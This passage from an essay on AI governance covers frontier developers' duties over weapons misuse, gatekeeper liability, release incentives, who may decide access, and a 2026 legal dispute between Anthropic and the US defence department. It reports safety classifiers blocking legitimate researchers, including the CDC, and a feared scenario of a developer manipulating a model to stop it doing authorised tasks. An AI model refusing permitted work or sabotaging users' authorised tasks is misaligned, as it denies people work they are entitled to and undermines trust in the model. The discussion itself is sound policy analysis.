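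Only a few countries could supply reactors when the trigger list began, so a small group could effectively refuse supply. Frontier AI also has few developers, although open-weight models follow theirs within months. Even nuclear suppliers can lose this advantage. In 2025, the US Commerce Department suspended some existing export licences during a review of trade with China, while also restricting nuclear equipment. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) discusses an article in which a Chinese analyst said that American controls on chips had "real teeth" but the nuclear ones did not, because China had replaced much of the imported technology. As Hatz notes, AI proposals that depend on a club of advanced states also risk the complaint of inequality that other countries have long made about the nuclear rules.

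A nuclear vendor can lose an export licence, and an operator can lose permission to run a reactor. AI developers in the United States have no comparable licence.

Secrecy is the condition that AI could most easily meet. Government testers in the United States and Britain already handle confidential information about frontier models, though only with the developers' consent. The chemical industry's experience suggests that trade secrets alone do not justify refusing inspection. Model weights need stronger protection than most factory records, but inspectors could run many useful tests on the developer's own computers without removing the weights.

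AI developers also have less to lose by staying outside such a system than chemical exporters did in 1997. The main exception is Europe, where the Commission can keep a model off the market if its developer does not comply.

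## What do companies with this power owe the public?

Statutes and licences set out most of the obligations of nuclear vendors and chemical manufacturers, but they cover much less of what AI developers owe the public, which is largely a moral question. A developer may have obligations because its product contributes to harm, because it has knowledge and control that nobody else has, or because it stands in for a state that has not acted. How much each of these reasons requires of a developer depends on whether it runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights.

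### Contributing to harm

The best-known international standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new legal obligations, but under them every company is expected to respect human rights wherever it operates, even if national law requires less or its government is failing in its own duties. A biological attack would violate the right to life, so the standard applies to a company whose product might help someone carry one out.

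The company's response should depend on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should end or prevent its own part and help repair the damage. If its product is linked to the harm only through a business relationship, the company should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct. If it has no leverage, it should try to gain some. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship.

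Suppose a customer uses a model on the developer's servers to prepare an attack. The customer causes the harm, but the developer has arguably contributed to it if the model gave significant help and the developer had neglected an obvious safeguard, because the Guiding Principles count omissions as well as actions. If the model only corrected the customer's spelling, the developer is at most linked to the harm. It still has leverage over the customer, since it can refuse requests and close the account.

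When a company releases open weights, it makes more sense to treat publication itself as its contribution to any resulting harm than to say it owes less because it gave up control. That narrow reading would reduce the company's responsibility because a stranger who downloads the model has no continuing relationship with the developer and can ignore its wishes. If publication is the contribution, the company has to deal with the risk before it publishes, while it still can. The Guiding Principles support this by telling companies that cannot address every harm at once to start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable.

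The principles give less guidance on how much risk is acceptable. They also ask companies to consult the people who might be harmed. A mining company can do this by visiting a village, but a pandemic could affect anyone, so an AI developer would have to consult independent experts instead, which the principles allow.

A company's contribution is harder to establish when many companies contribute. Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, used the example of the clothing industry, where retailers, contractors and shoppers all play a part in sweatshop conditions that none of them directs. Under what she called the liability model, people look for a particular agent whose voluntary, informed action caused a particular harm, and treat everything else as normal background. Under her alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions sustain the process that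 produces the harm bears some responsibility and must help change that process, whether or not they can be blamed for its results.

Young's factory owners said that competitors would undercut them if they treated workers better, and AI developers likewise point to rivals to explain why they cannot slow down. Ordinary industry practice, such as judging each new model against the latest rival, can therefore raise the danger even when nobody breaks a rule. But Young was writing about thousands of firms and millions of shoppers, whose separate effects nobody could trace. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each knows what it has released. If one published a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, it would be right to blame that company, and Young kept the liability model for such cases.

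### Knowledge and control that nobody else has

Anyone who alone can see a danger and easily stop it has a reason to act, even if they did nothing to create it. Before a model is released, only its developer and any testers the developer admits know what it can do without its safeguards. After release, only the developer can read what people ask on its service. Anthropic saw the chikungunya project because a grant application passed through its servers, and it could block the request immediately.

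A company's duties must cover what it could readily find out as well as what it knows. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid them would be to stop testing. US export law similarly treats a seller's deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Ability alone would also justify too much intervention. A developer that can read private messages could search them for tax fraud or adultery, but few people would want it to. The argument from ability is strongest for CBRN weapons because the possible harm is so large and so few others can prevent it. A developer loses its special control over a model when it publishes the weights, but it may still learn of a flaw before anyone else and can then at least warn people.

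### Standing in for a state

In *Agents of Justice*, Onora O'Neill (2001) questioned the common assumption that states are the primary agents of justice, which decide how to put its principles into practice, and companies are secondary agents, which contribute mainly by complying. This division of labour fails when a state is too weak to do its part, and O'Neill wanted more recognition for what companies and other bodies can contribute then.

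In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department took two frontier models offline the day it arrived, so the United States is not weak in the ordinary sense. But no American official with weapons expertise can require a developer to hand over its full CBRN evaluations and then judge them. The government is weak in this narrower sense, and to that extent O'Neill's argument applies.

A state that cannot act also differs from one that has decided not to. If a legislature has considered a question and decided not to act, a company that acts anyway may be overriding a public choice. A state's inability to act therefore supports only a modest, temporary role for the company. It should do what any competent government would plainly require, such as refusing to help design a known weapon, and hand the task over when a government is ready for it. What a company owes is separate from whether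 it has any right to settle more contested questions, such as which countries' scientists may use its best model.

### Should the law make AI developers liable as gatekeepers?

A moral duty does not automatically justify a legal penalty. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit misconduct themselves but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies his framework to internet companies.

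There must be serious misconduct that workable penalties cannot deter. AI developers' situation easily meets this condition, because someone willing to die in an attack does not fear prison and a state weapons programme has little reason to fear a foreign court.

Private incentives to act as gatekeepers must also be missing or inadequate. AI companies have some incentive, since none wants its model to help start an epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often companies test, and what they promise to do about the results. One careless developer could undo much of the others' work, and even a careful one could lose only a fraction of what the public would lose in a disaster.

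Kraakman's third condition is the hardest for AI developers to meet. It requires a gatekeeper that can and will reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. The operator in the chikungunya case, for example, could turn to more permissive models. A single developer meets the condition only while its model is clearly ahead of the alternatives. Frontier developers together come closer, which is a reason to apply any liability to the whole industry. A company that publishes its model's weights can act as a gatekeeper only at release.

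Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A classifier can recognise a novice's question about a known weapon fairly cheaply. It cannot reliably recognise a trained scientist with a false explanation, and trying to do so mostly burdens honest users. Kraakman counted such burdens on innocent third parties as costs, but Laidlaw (2010) objects in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that writers in his tradition treat the people being screened as possible wrongdoers and pay little attention to their rights. Her criticism applies to the case of the virologists whom Fable 5 refused.

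Kraakman distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A bouncer turns away bad customers, a chaperone supervises a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower tells the authorities. AI developers now do all three. They are weakest as chaperones because they may know a user only through thousands of messages sent under a false name, whereas a lawyer usually knows who the client is and what the client's business does.

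Two American court cases from the 1990s show how liability can backfire. CompuServe, an online service, escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because a court regarded it as a passive distributor. A court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy had tried to screen what its users posted. The second ruling gave online services a reason to stop screening, and Congress overrode it in 1996. A law that punished AI developers for whatever their monitoring revealed would similarly give them a reason to stop monitoring.

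*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) also argues that gatekeeper liability is hard to justify in general, because it has to deter wrongdoing more efficiently than punishing the wrongdoers and their firms directly. Gatekeeper liability meets that test more easily for mass-casualty weapons than for accounting fraud, since direct punishment is so poor at deterring mass-casualty attackers. An AI developer is also more than a gatekeeper because it made the product and earns money from its use, so holding it responsible is closer to holding a manufacturer responsible.

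Some people would move the law in the opposite direction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over their users' misuse. Developers would still face other liability, including under statutes. The protection might persuade companies to join, but the public would then depend heavily on how strict the scheme was. Liability carries a risk too. *The New Gatekeepers*, about private firms as public enforcers, warns that a badly designed system can give companies "unaccountable authority" over the people they police.

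On balance, Kraakman's conditions support penalizing developers that neglect specified, affordable precautions, but not making them pay for everything their users do.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company can release a new model to everyone or only to vetted users. General release would earn the company $50 million more, but it would also add a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Multiplying that cost by its probability gives an expected cost of $200 million, so restricted release is clearly better for the public.

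But the company can lose only the $100 billion it has, so its expected cost is $20 million, and it can expect to gain $30 million by releasing the model to everyone. Legal liability for the full $1 trillion would not change its decision because it could not pay, and California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to matter. To change the decision, the law would have to raise the company's expected cost above $50 million or require the restriction.

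Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release a similar model to everyone, whatever the first company does. The first company's restraint then prevents the added risk only 20% of the time, so it averts an expected $40 million of harm. Even a company that cared about public harm as much as its own money would not give up $50 million to avert $40 million. But if both companies hold back, together they give up $100 million and avert $200 million of harm.

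| Who decides, and what they count | Gain from general release | Expected harm from general release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, counting only its own losses | $50 million | $20 million | Release |
| One company, counting all harm, with no rival | $50 million | $200 million | Restrict |
| One company, counting all harm, with a rival 80% likely to release | $50 million | $40 million | Release |
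| Both companies together, counting all harm | $100 million | $200 million | Both restrict |

Two assumptions affect the example's answer. The first is that one release creates the full risk, so a second adds none. The second is that profit can stand for social benefit.

### Must a company do more than obey the law?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should make money for shareholders within the rules of society and leave public purposes to elected governments. His argument is strong in the case of AI. Legislators can weigh the risk of an attack against the value of cheap medical advice, and voters can remove them if they judge badly. A company's executives have no such mandate. If they hold back a lawful product because they judge it too risky, customers and researchers who never agreed to that decision have to go without it. Legislators may also have chosen not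 to regulate a practice, as New York's did when they dropped the safety standard from the RAISE Act.

This argument works best when lawmakers know enough to write a good rule. Here, the companies have most of the information, and they can usually finish a new model before a legislature can pass a law. When lawmakers decline to require a precaution, companies are still free to take it. Friedman himself expected companies to respect ethical custom as well as law, and the custom against helping people commit mass murder is among the most widely shared.

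His objection does succeed against the more ambitious claim that companies should pursue whatever they believe is good for the world, but it does not rule out a narrower duty not to contribute to grave and irreversible harm.

### What if a rival will release anyway?

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Measuring it makes sense because, if a downloadable model already gives the same dangerous help, a company that restricts its own model inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Restraint could make things worse if it sent customers to a developer with weaker safeguards. Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct when it dropped its commitment to pause.

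But a company can test a rival's existing model, whereas it can only guess how likely the rival is to release a future one, and it profits from guessing high. In the worked example, restraint becomes worthwhile once the chance of the rival's release falls below 75%, and nobody can reliably tell 75% from 80% in such a forecast.

The assumption that a second release adds no risk is also doubtful. Two models have different strengths, and their safeguards fail in different ways, so an attacker with access to both has more chances to succeed. The rival's 80% chance of releasing accounts for $160 million of the expected harm. If a second release added more than $10 million to that amount, an increase of just over 6%, the first company's restraint would avert more than the $50 million it costs.

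*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. If costs fall at close to that rate, restraint by today's leading companies can only delay the spread of a capability, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

If each company releases because it predicts the other will, both predictions come true, and the public ends up $100 million worse off than if neither had released. The objection may excuse a company from holding back alone, but it also gives the company a strong reason to seek an agreement.

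Some philosophers would reject the calculation altogether. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Judged by outcomes alone, he should accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. Under the United Nations standard, a company should likewise end its own contribution to harm, with no exception for harm that a competitor would have caused anyway. This is a strong reason not to supply help that a company knows is dangerous. It has much less force where the model adds almost nothing to what is freely available, because then the company has hardly contributed.

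### Does restriction harm research and defence?

People benefit every day from a model that is good at biology, while the disaster it might help cause may never happen. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear uplift for novices, but the blocks on Fable 5 did hold back drug developers. Because much of biology is dual-use, a broad block could weaken defence more than attack, especially if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

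Open weights bring further benefits. Özcan and colleagues note that the number of open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew by 98% in 2024, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They also cite an estimate that open-source software in general will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little direct evidence of what open AI models contribute.

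Profit leaves out most such benefits, and counting them could reverse the result in the worked example. If the full social benefit were more than four times the company's profit, general release would be right even if the company had no rival. The two companies would do more harm than good by both holding back if the benefit were more than twice the profit.

This is a good argument against crude restrictions but a less persuasive one against careful restrictions, because a company can narrow its blocks and give vetted researchers more access. A developer that turns away honest scientists owes them that effort. It also owes them a way to complain, since the Guiding Principles ask companies to provide a grievance procedure for people they may harm.

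Open models rule out trusted access, so a developer can only publish or withhold them. Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right because publication cannot be reversed.

### The duties that follow

| Duty | Main ground | Does it hold whatever rivals do? |
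|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Contribution, and unique access before release | Yes |
| Take precautions | Contribution | Cheap ones do, but the costliest depend on others |
| Disclose failures | Unique knowledge | Yes |
| Warn those at risk | Unique knowledge | Yes |
| Support common rules | Standing in for a state, and shared responsibility | The duty to try does, but success depends on others |

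A developer should test whether its model gives significant help with CBRN weapons before releasing it, and again after major changes. Competition does not excuse skipping these tests, because a company cannot know its model's marginal risk without them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends specifying who checks the work and setting thresholds with a safety margin, since dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Companies have sometimes fallen well short of these standards. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

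**Precautions.** A company should block plain requests for help with a weapon and protect its model weights from theft even if its rivals do neither, because these measures are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But withholding a whole model or pausing development can lose a company its place in the market, and may avert little harm if others carry on. How much a company must sacrifice therefore depends partly on what its rivals do, although it should require stronger evidence about them before taking a step it cannot reverse.

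**Disclosure.** When a safeguard fails, outsiders need enough information to judge the company's response. The Guiding Principles allow the company to withhold details that would endanger people or reveal legitimate commercial secrets. A developer could meet this standard by announcing a failure promptly and giving technical details only to those who can help repair it. Anthropic's disclosure of its eleven-month gap in biological screening was commendable but slow. A company still has this duty when its rivals stay silent, though their silence makes honesty harder, because a company that reports its failures gets bad headlines while one that never looks for them appears safer.

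A developer that finds credible signs of weapons work should warn an authority that can act on them, and should also warn other developers if the user is likely to try their models next. A warning is most useful when the user can get help elsewhere. The duty to warn is weaker when the evidence is weaker, because a mistaken report could ruin an innocent scientist.

**Common rules.** Young notes that people usually defend state labour standards on the grounds that they stop unscrupulous employers from underselling decent ones. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. A company that says competition prevents it from being more careful should support rules that would also bind its competitors. If it lobbies against such rules, it can no longer use competition as an excuse. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's lobbying should be consistent with its stated commitments.

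For the most expensive precautions, a company can promise to hold back if its main rivals do the same. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree to, so a statute would be safer. Companies would also have a reason to break such a promise. In the worked example, each company would still gain $30 million by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so neither could safely rely on the other unless an outsider could check compliance and punish a breach.

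## What gives a company the right to decide who gets access?

A company could meet all of these duties and still lack the legitimate authority to decide who may use its model. A biologist who lost access when Anthropic launched Fable 5 could agree that the block was sensible but ask why a private firm should decide what she may study with the best available tool.

A company's simplest claim to this right is that it owns the model and may turn customers away, as any shop may. That claim is good if customers can go elsewhere, but weaker when a few companies control something that researchers around the world need and set standing rules about who may have it. Such rules start to resemble government, and they need a better justification than ownership.

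### Theories of legitimate authority

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization the right to rule. These bodies make rules and penalize those who break them, although no world electorate chose them. If such a body is legitimate, people have reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they dislike a particular one. Buchanan and Keohane set the standard for legitimacy lower than justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and no institution would get enough support if everyone insisted on their own ideal.

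Their standard first requires the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The institution must also avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people could not get without it, and keep to its stated procedures and goals. Outsiders must be able to learn how it works, challenge its policies, and seek changes in whom it answers to and for what. Legitimacy is partly a matter of degree, because an institution that meets more of these conditions has a stronger claim.

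Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standards for bodies that states create, not for companies with shareholders. Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, so they can apply more widely. They fit AI developers imperfectly but well enough to be useful.

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental rules, the political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private bodies acquire authority. A state may delegate it, usually to help carry out a treaty. Or private bodies may write their own rules and persuade others to adopt them, as happened with organic food and green building. Green calls this entrepreneurial authority. In her chapter *A Theory of Private Authority*, she argues that people consent to private rules largely because they benefit from the rule-makers' expertise.

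No state has delegated the choice of users to AI developers. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and advance clearance for frontier models, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The order set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to a model before release. The government therefore knowingly left release decisions to companies but did not say how they should choose their users.

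Developers' authority is closer to Green's entrepreneurial kind, except that the people it affects have not chosen to adopt the rules. Builders choose whether to follow a green building standard, but a classifier can block a virologist's question even if she has never been a customer.

### How AI developers measure up

Developers have some democratic consent to restrict access. European legislators require providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, which implies that they approve of some restrictions on use. In the United States, the government mostly tolerates the companies' choices. Scientists in other countries have no say in either arrangement, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.

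Refusing to answer a virology question does not violate a basic human right such as physical security, so developers probably pass the test of avoiding serious injustice. Their best claim to the right to decide is that they provide a benefit nobody else does, since only a developer can screen requests on its own service. This claim weakens if a government sets up a better system or if downloadable models become as capable as the developers' own.

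The record on integrity is mixed. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors, but a single failure that the company disclosed is not the "pattern of egregious disparity" that Buchanan and Keohane describe. It is more troubling that companies frequently rewrite their safety policies, since a company can always comply with its own rules if it changes them before it would break them.

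Developers are weakest on openness to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, because outsiders can reasonably assume the worst about both. Frontier developers publish a good deal, but they withhold the detailed rules of their classifiers because attackers would study them. That is a sound reason to keep the rules from the public, but not from a trustworthy outside reviewer.

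A company has a strong claim to the right to refuse obvious requests for help with a weapon, because hardly anyone could reasonably object. Its claim is much weaker when it decides which scientists or countries to trust, because people reasonably disagree about those choices and the scientists and countries affected have no say in them.

### The vaccine researcher who gets refused

A vaccine researcher in a country where Anthropic offers its service may find that a classifier blocks her question about a virus. She can then apply for trusted access if the company offers it for her field. The company's manual vetting and security requirements are sensible, but they probably favour well-known universities and large firms, which can easily document who they are and how they protect their systems. A small laboratory may do equally good work but have no compliance office to prepare that documentation.

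She has little recourse if the company says no. Anthropic lets users appeal when it bans their accounts, but its own staff decide the appeal. She gets no hearing if the company blocks her question, and no outside body can order it to reconsider.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its own partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. A classifier can evidently block even a user with excellent credentials. The company can correct the mistake if the user can get its attention, which would be harder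 for a provincial hospital than for the CDC.

A researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve cannot apply. OpenAI also excludes some countries, including China. Anthropic's main argument for its regional block is that authoritarian governments can compel organisations under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This is a serious reason to refuse a military institute but a poor one to refuse a children's hospital, whose staff would be judged by their government's conduct rather than their own. A company may reply that it cannot reliably distinguish the two from abroad, especially when some users hide who they are, as several scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report did. A regional block is also easy to apply and explain, but most of the people it harms pose no danger.

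### What the treaties promise about peaceful use

Governments that gave up these weapons received promises about peaceful science in return. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided a state keeps its other commitments under the treaty. Article X of the BWC commits parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Parties able to do so must also cooperate in applying biological discoveries to preventing disease. Article XI of the CWC contains a similar promise about chemistry and bars parties from keeping restrictions on peaceful trade and research that are incompatible with the treaty.

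The vaccine researcher cannot use Article X against an AI company. The treaty's promises are between states, and no article requires a government to make a private company sell anything. Under international law, a company's conduct counts as its government's only in limited circumstances, such as when the government directs it. If the researcher's government complained to the United States, American diplomats could answer that the US government had restricted nothing.

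The answer would be different if a government had ordered the restriction. The US Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an act of state, so other governments could have asked whether it was compatible with Articles X and XI. They have asked this for decades about Western export controls on biological and chemical goods, which developing countries in particular have called discriminatory. A company's regional block can have much the same effect, but no one has to defend it at a treaty conference.

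The treaties' promises are all conditional. A state may restrict help that would contribute to a weapon, so blocking dangerous virology questions is consistent with the bargain. Blocking an entire population is harder to reconcile with it because that also blocks harmless work. The treaties don't make such a block unlawful, but they are good evidence of what governments agreed was fair.

### The Pentagon dispute

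In early 2026 the US Department of Defense challenged Anthropic's right to limit how the government used Claude. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not CBRN, but it raised the same question of who should set the limits.

Anthropic and the defence department had worked together without trouble. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

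In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

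On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments that relied on them. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a critique from an Indian think tank, notes that the government had never applied the supply-chain risk label to an American company.

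Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the government and Anthropic were discussing how agencies might use the company's new Mythos model. The California court could not reconcile either fact with a real fear of sabotage.

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict. The two courts then reached opposite results:

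| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Main reasons | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism, gave it no hearing beforehand and exceeded the statute | The Secretary stayed within his powers and had reasonable grounds for concern |
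| Practical effect | The government-wide ban and the contractor boycott were unlawful | The department may remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

The judges also disagreed about the risk that Anthropic would interfere with Claude. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter it during a military operation. The California court found that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery, and that government lawyers had largely abandoned the claim. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company could do that before delivery, so the lack of later access does not fully address his concern. But the department and its cloud providers test each new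 model before using it, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic would actually sabotage one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its work.

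### Who should set limits on military use?

The government's best argument is democratic accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president who abuses that power, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander cannot reasonably depend on a supplier answering the phone. The department also has to trust whoever trains the model, because it cannot fully inspect how the model works. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

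Anthropic's best argument is that it was declining to sell a product, not giving anyone orders. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The department could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Anthropic also knows how its models fail, and a manufacturer that believes its product is unsafe for a particular use ought to say so.

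Anthropic's expertise supports its limit on targeting better than its limit on surveillance, because whether Claude can reliably choose targets is largely a technical question, and the answer may change with better models. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept, which is a political question. The company was entitled to refuse to take part, as a citizen might, but its refusal could not settle the matter for the country. Congress could, and Anthropic's point that the law is outdated is an argument for new legislation.

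The government was entitled to stop buying Claude, as the California court accepted, but it had a much weaker claim to punish the company by cutting it off from other customers. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors rather than to the people its rules affect. A developer that must please the Defense Department to survive has a similar problem, because it would face severe consequences for keeping a limit the department opposed and none for having weak biological safeguards.

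Anthropic won in California partly because the government penalised it without first giving it a chance to respond. The refused scientist could make a similar complaint about Anthropic. The Constitution requires governments, but not companies, to give people that chance, so Anthropic has no such legal duty to the people it turns away, though they might want a hearing for the same reasons it did.

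### Is the nonproliferation comparison itself a mistake?

Some critics object to describing AI companies' restrictions as nonproliferation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the comparison exaggerates how much anyone can control. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members hold something that others cannot get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium fit that description, but advanced chips fit it only partly, because smugglers move them and rivals will eventually make their own. The article adds that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes weapons easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

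Takshashila calls the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons "as much" an attempt at regulatory capture as a safety argument, because it presented a few leading companies as responsible stewards and justified barriers against their competitors. The comparison also unintentionally weakened the companies' own claim to control AI. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a private firm does, and on this account the Pentagon simply accepted what the companies had said about the danger.

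The Cairo Review develops this last point, arguing that Anthropic in effect accepted the main premise for state control when it withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous. The article predicts that control will tighten gradually, from reporting duties to government influence over releases and then priority access for the military. It does not expect the United States to seize AI companies soon, but considers seizure possible after a crisis. It also criticises Anthropic for combining the case for safety with that for keeping America ahead of China, because Beijing may then treat every safety standard as a tool of exclusion. Regional blocks give that suspicion some support.

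These criticisms are strongest against broad claims. A company that says only a few firms should build advanced AI, and is one of those firms, deserves suspicion. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and the case for restricting a specific capability depends on whether a model gives dangerous help that people cannot freely get elsewhere, not on the nuclear comparison. AI Frontiers itself recommends a different regulatory model as better, that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps drugs off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective.

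Goldstein develops the practical side of this reply in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. He expects political deadlock in Washington to last for years and argues that AI companies must meanwhile act as the "gamekeepers" of their own technology, with shared principles, common tests and uniform security. His case for acting is persuasive, but it justifies less authority for companies than he suggests. Buchanan and Keohane use "duty dumping" to mean assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. It would be a similar mistake to infer a right to decide from the same facts. A coalition of the leading developers would also be the club of incumbents that Takshashila distrusts, unless smaller companies and outsiders could challenge its rules.

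Governments would probably still get involved if developers stopped describing their restrictions in nuclear terms. Officials took an interest in Mythos because of what it could do to computer networks, and they would take a similar interest in a model that could help design a pathogen.

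## What kinds of oversight would close the gap?

Companies in five industries sell products or services that could help someone build a weapon, but governments supervise them very differently.

| Industry | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Penalty | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Mostly each company, within a general EU duty to reduce risk | The European Commission, plus US and UK testers if the company agrees | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in the EU, large fines and loss of the market | US developers that keep weak promises, and anyone running downloaded weights |
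| Exporters | Governments, often from lists they agree on together | The exporter first, then licensing officers | Fines, an export ban or prison | Sellers in countries with weak controls, and buyers who deceive honest sellers |
| DNA providers | At first the industry, now also US and Californian officials | Mostly the company, with federal testing on the way | Loss of federally funded customers; $5,000 a day in California from 2027 | Many suppliers with only private customers, and owners of older benchtop machines |
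| Nuclear vendors | Governments | Licensing officials before the sale, the IAEA after delivery | Loss of a licence, or prosecution | States with secret sites |
| Chemical plants | The CWC and national law | National officials and OPCW inspectors | Fines or prosecution under national law | Undeclared plants, and companies in states with no implementing law |

Each AI company still mostly writes its own standard, so an outside checker has little to measure the company against. The main reform proposals would each add some outside supervision, but none would be enough alone.

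### Confidential test results

Sofi wants the law to make AI developers submit their CBRN test results to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. A developer would hand over its full methods and results, including whatever it redacts from public summaries. The body's scientists could ask why the company tested for one weapon and not another, or whether its testers had tried hard enough to find out what the model can do. American law does not yet provide for this kind of questioning.

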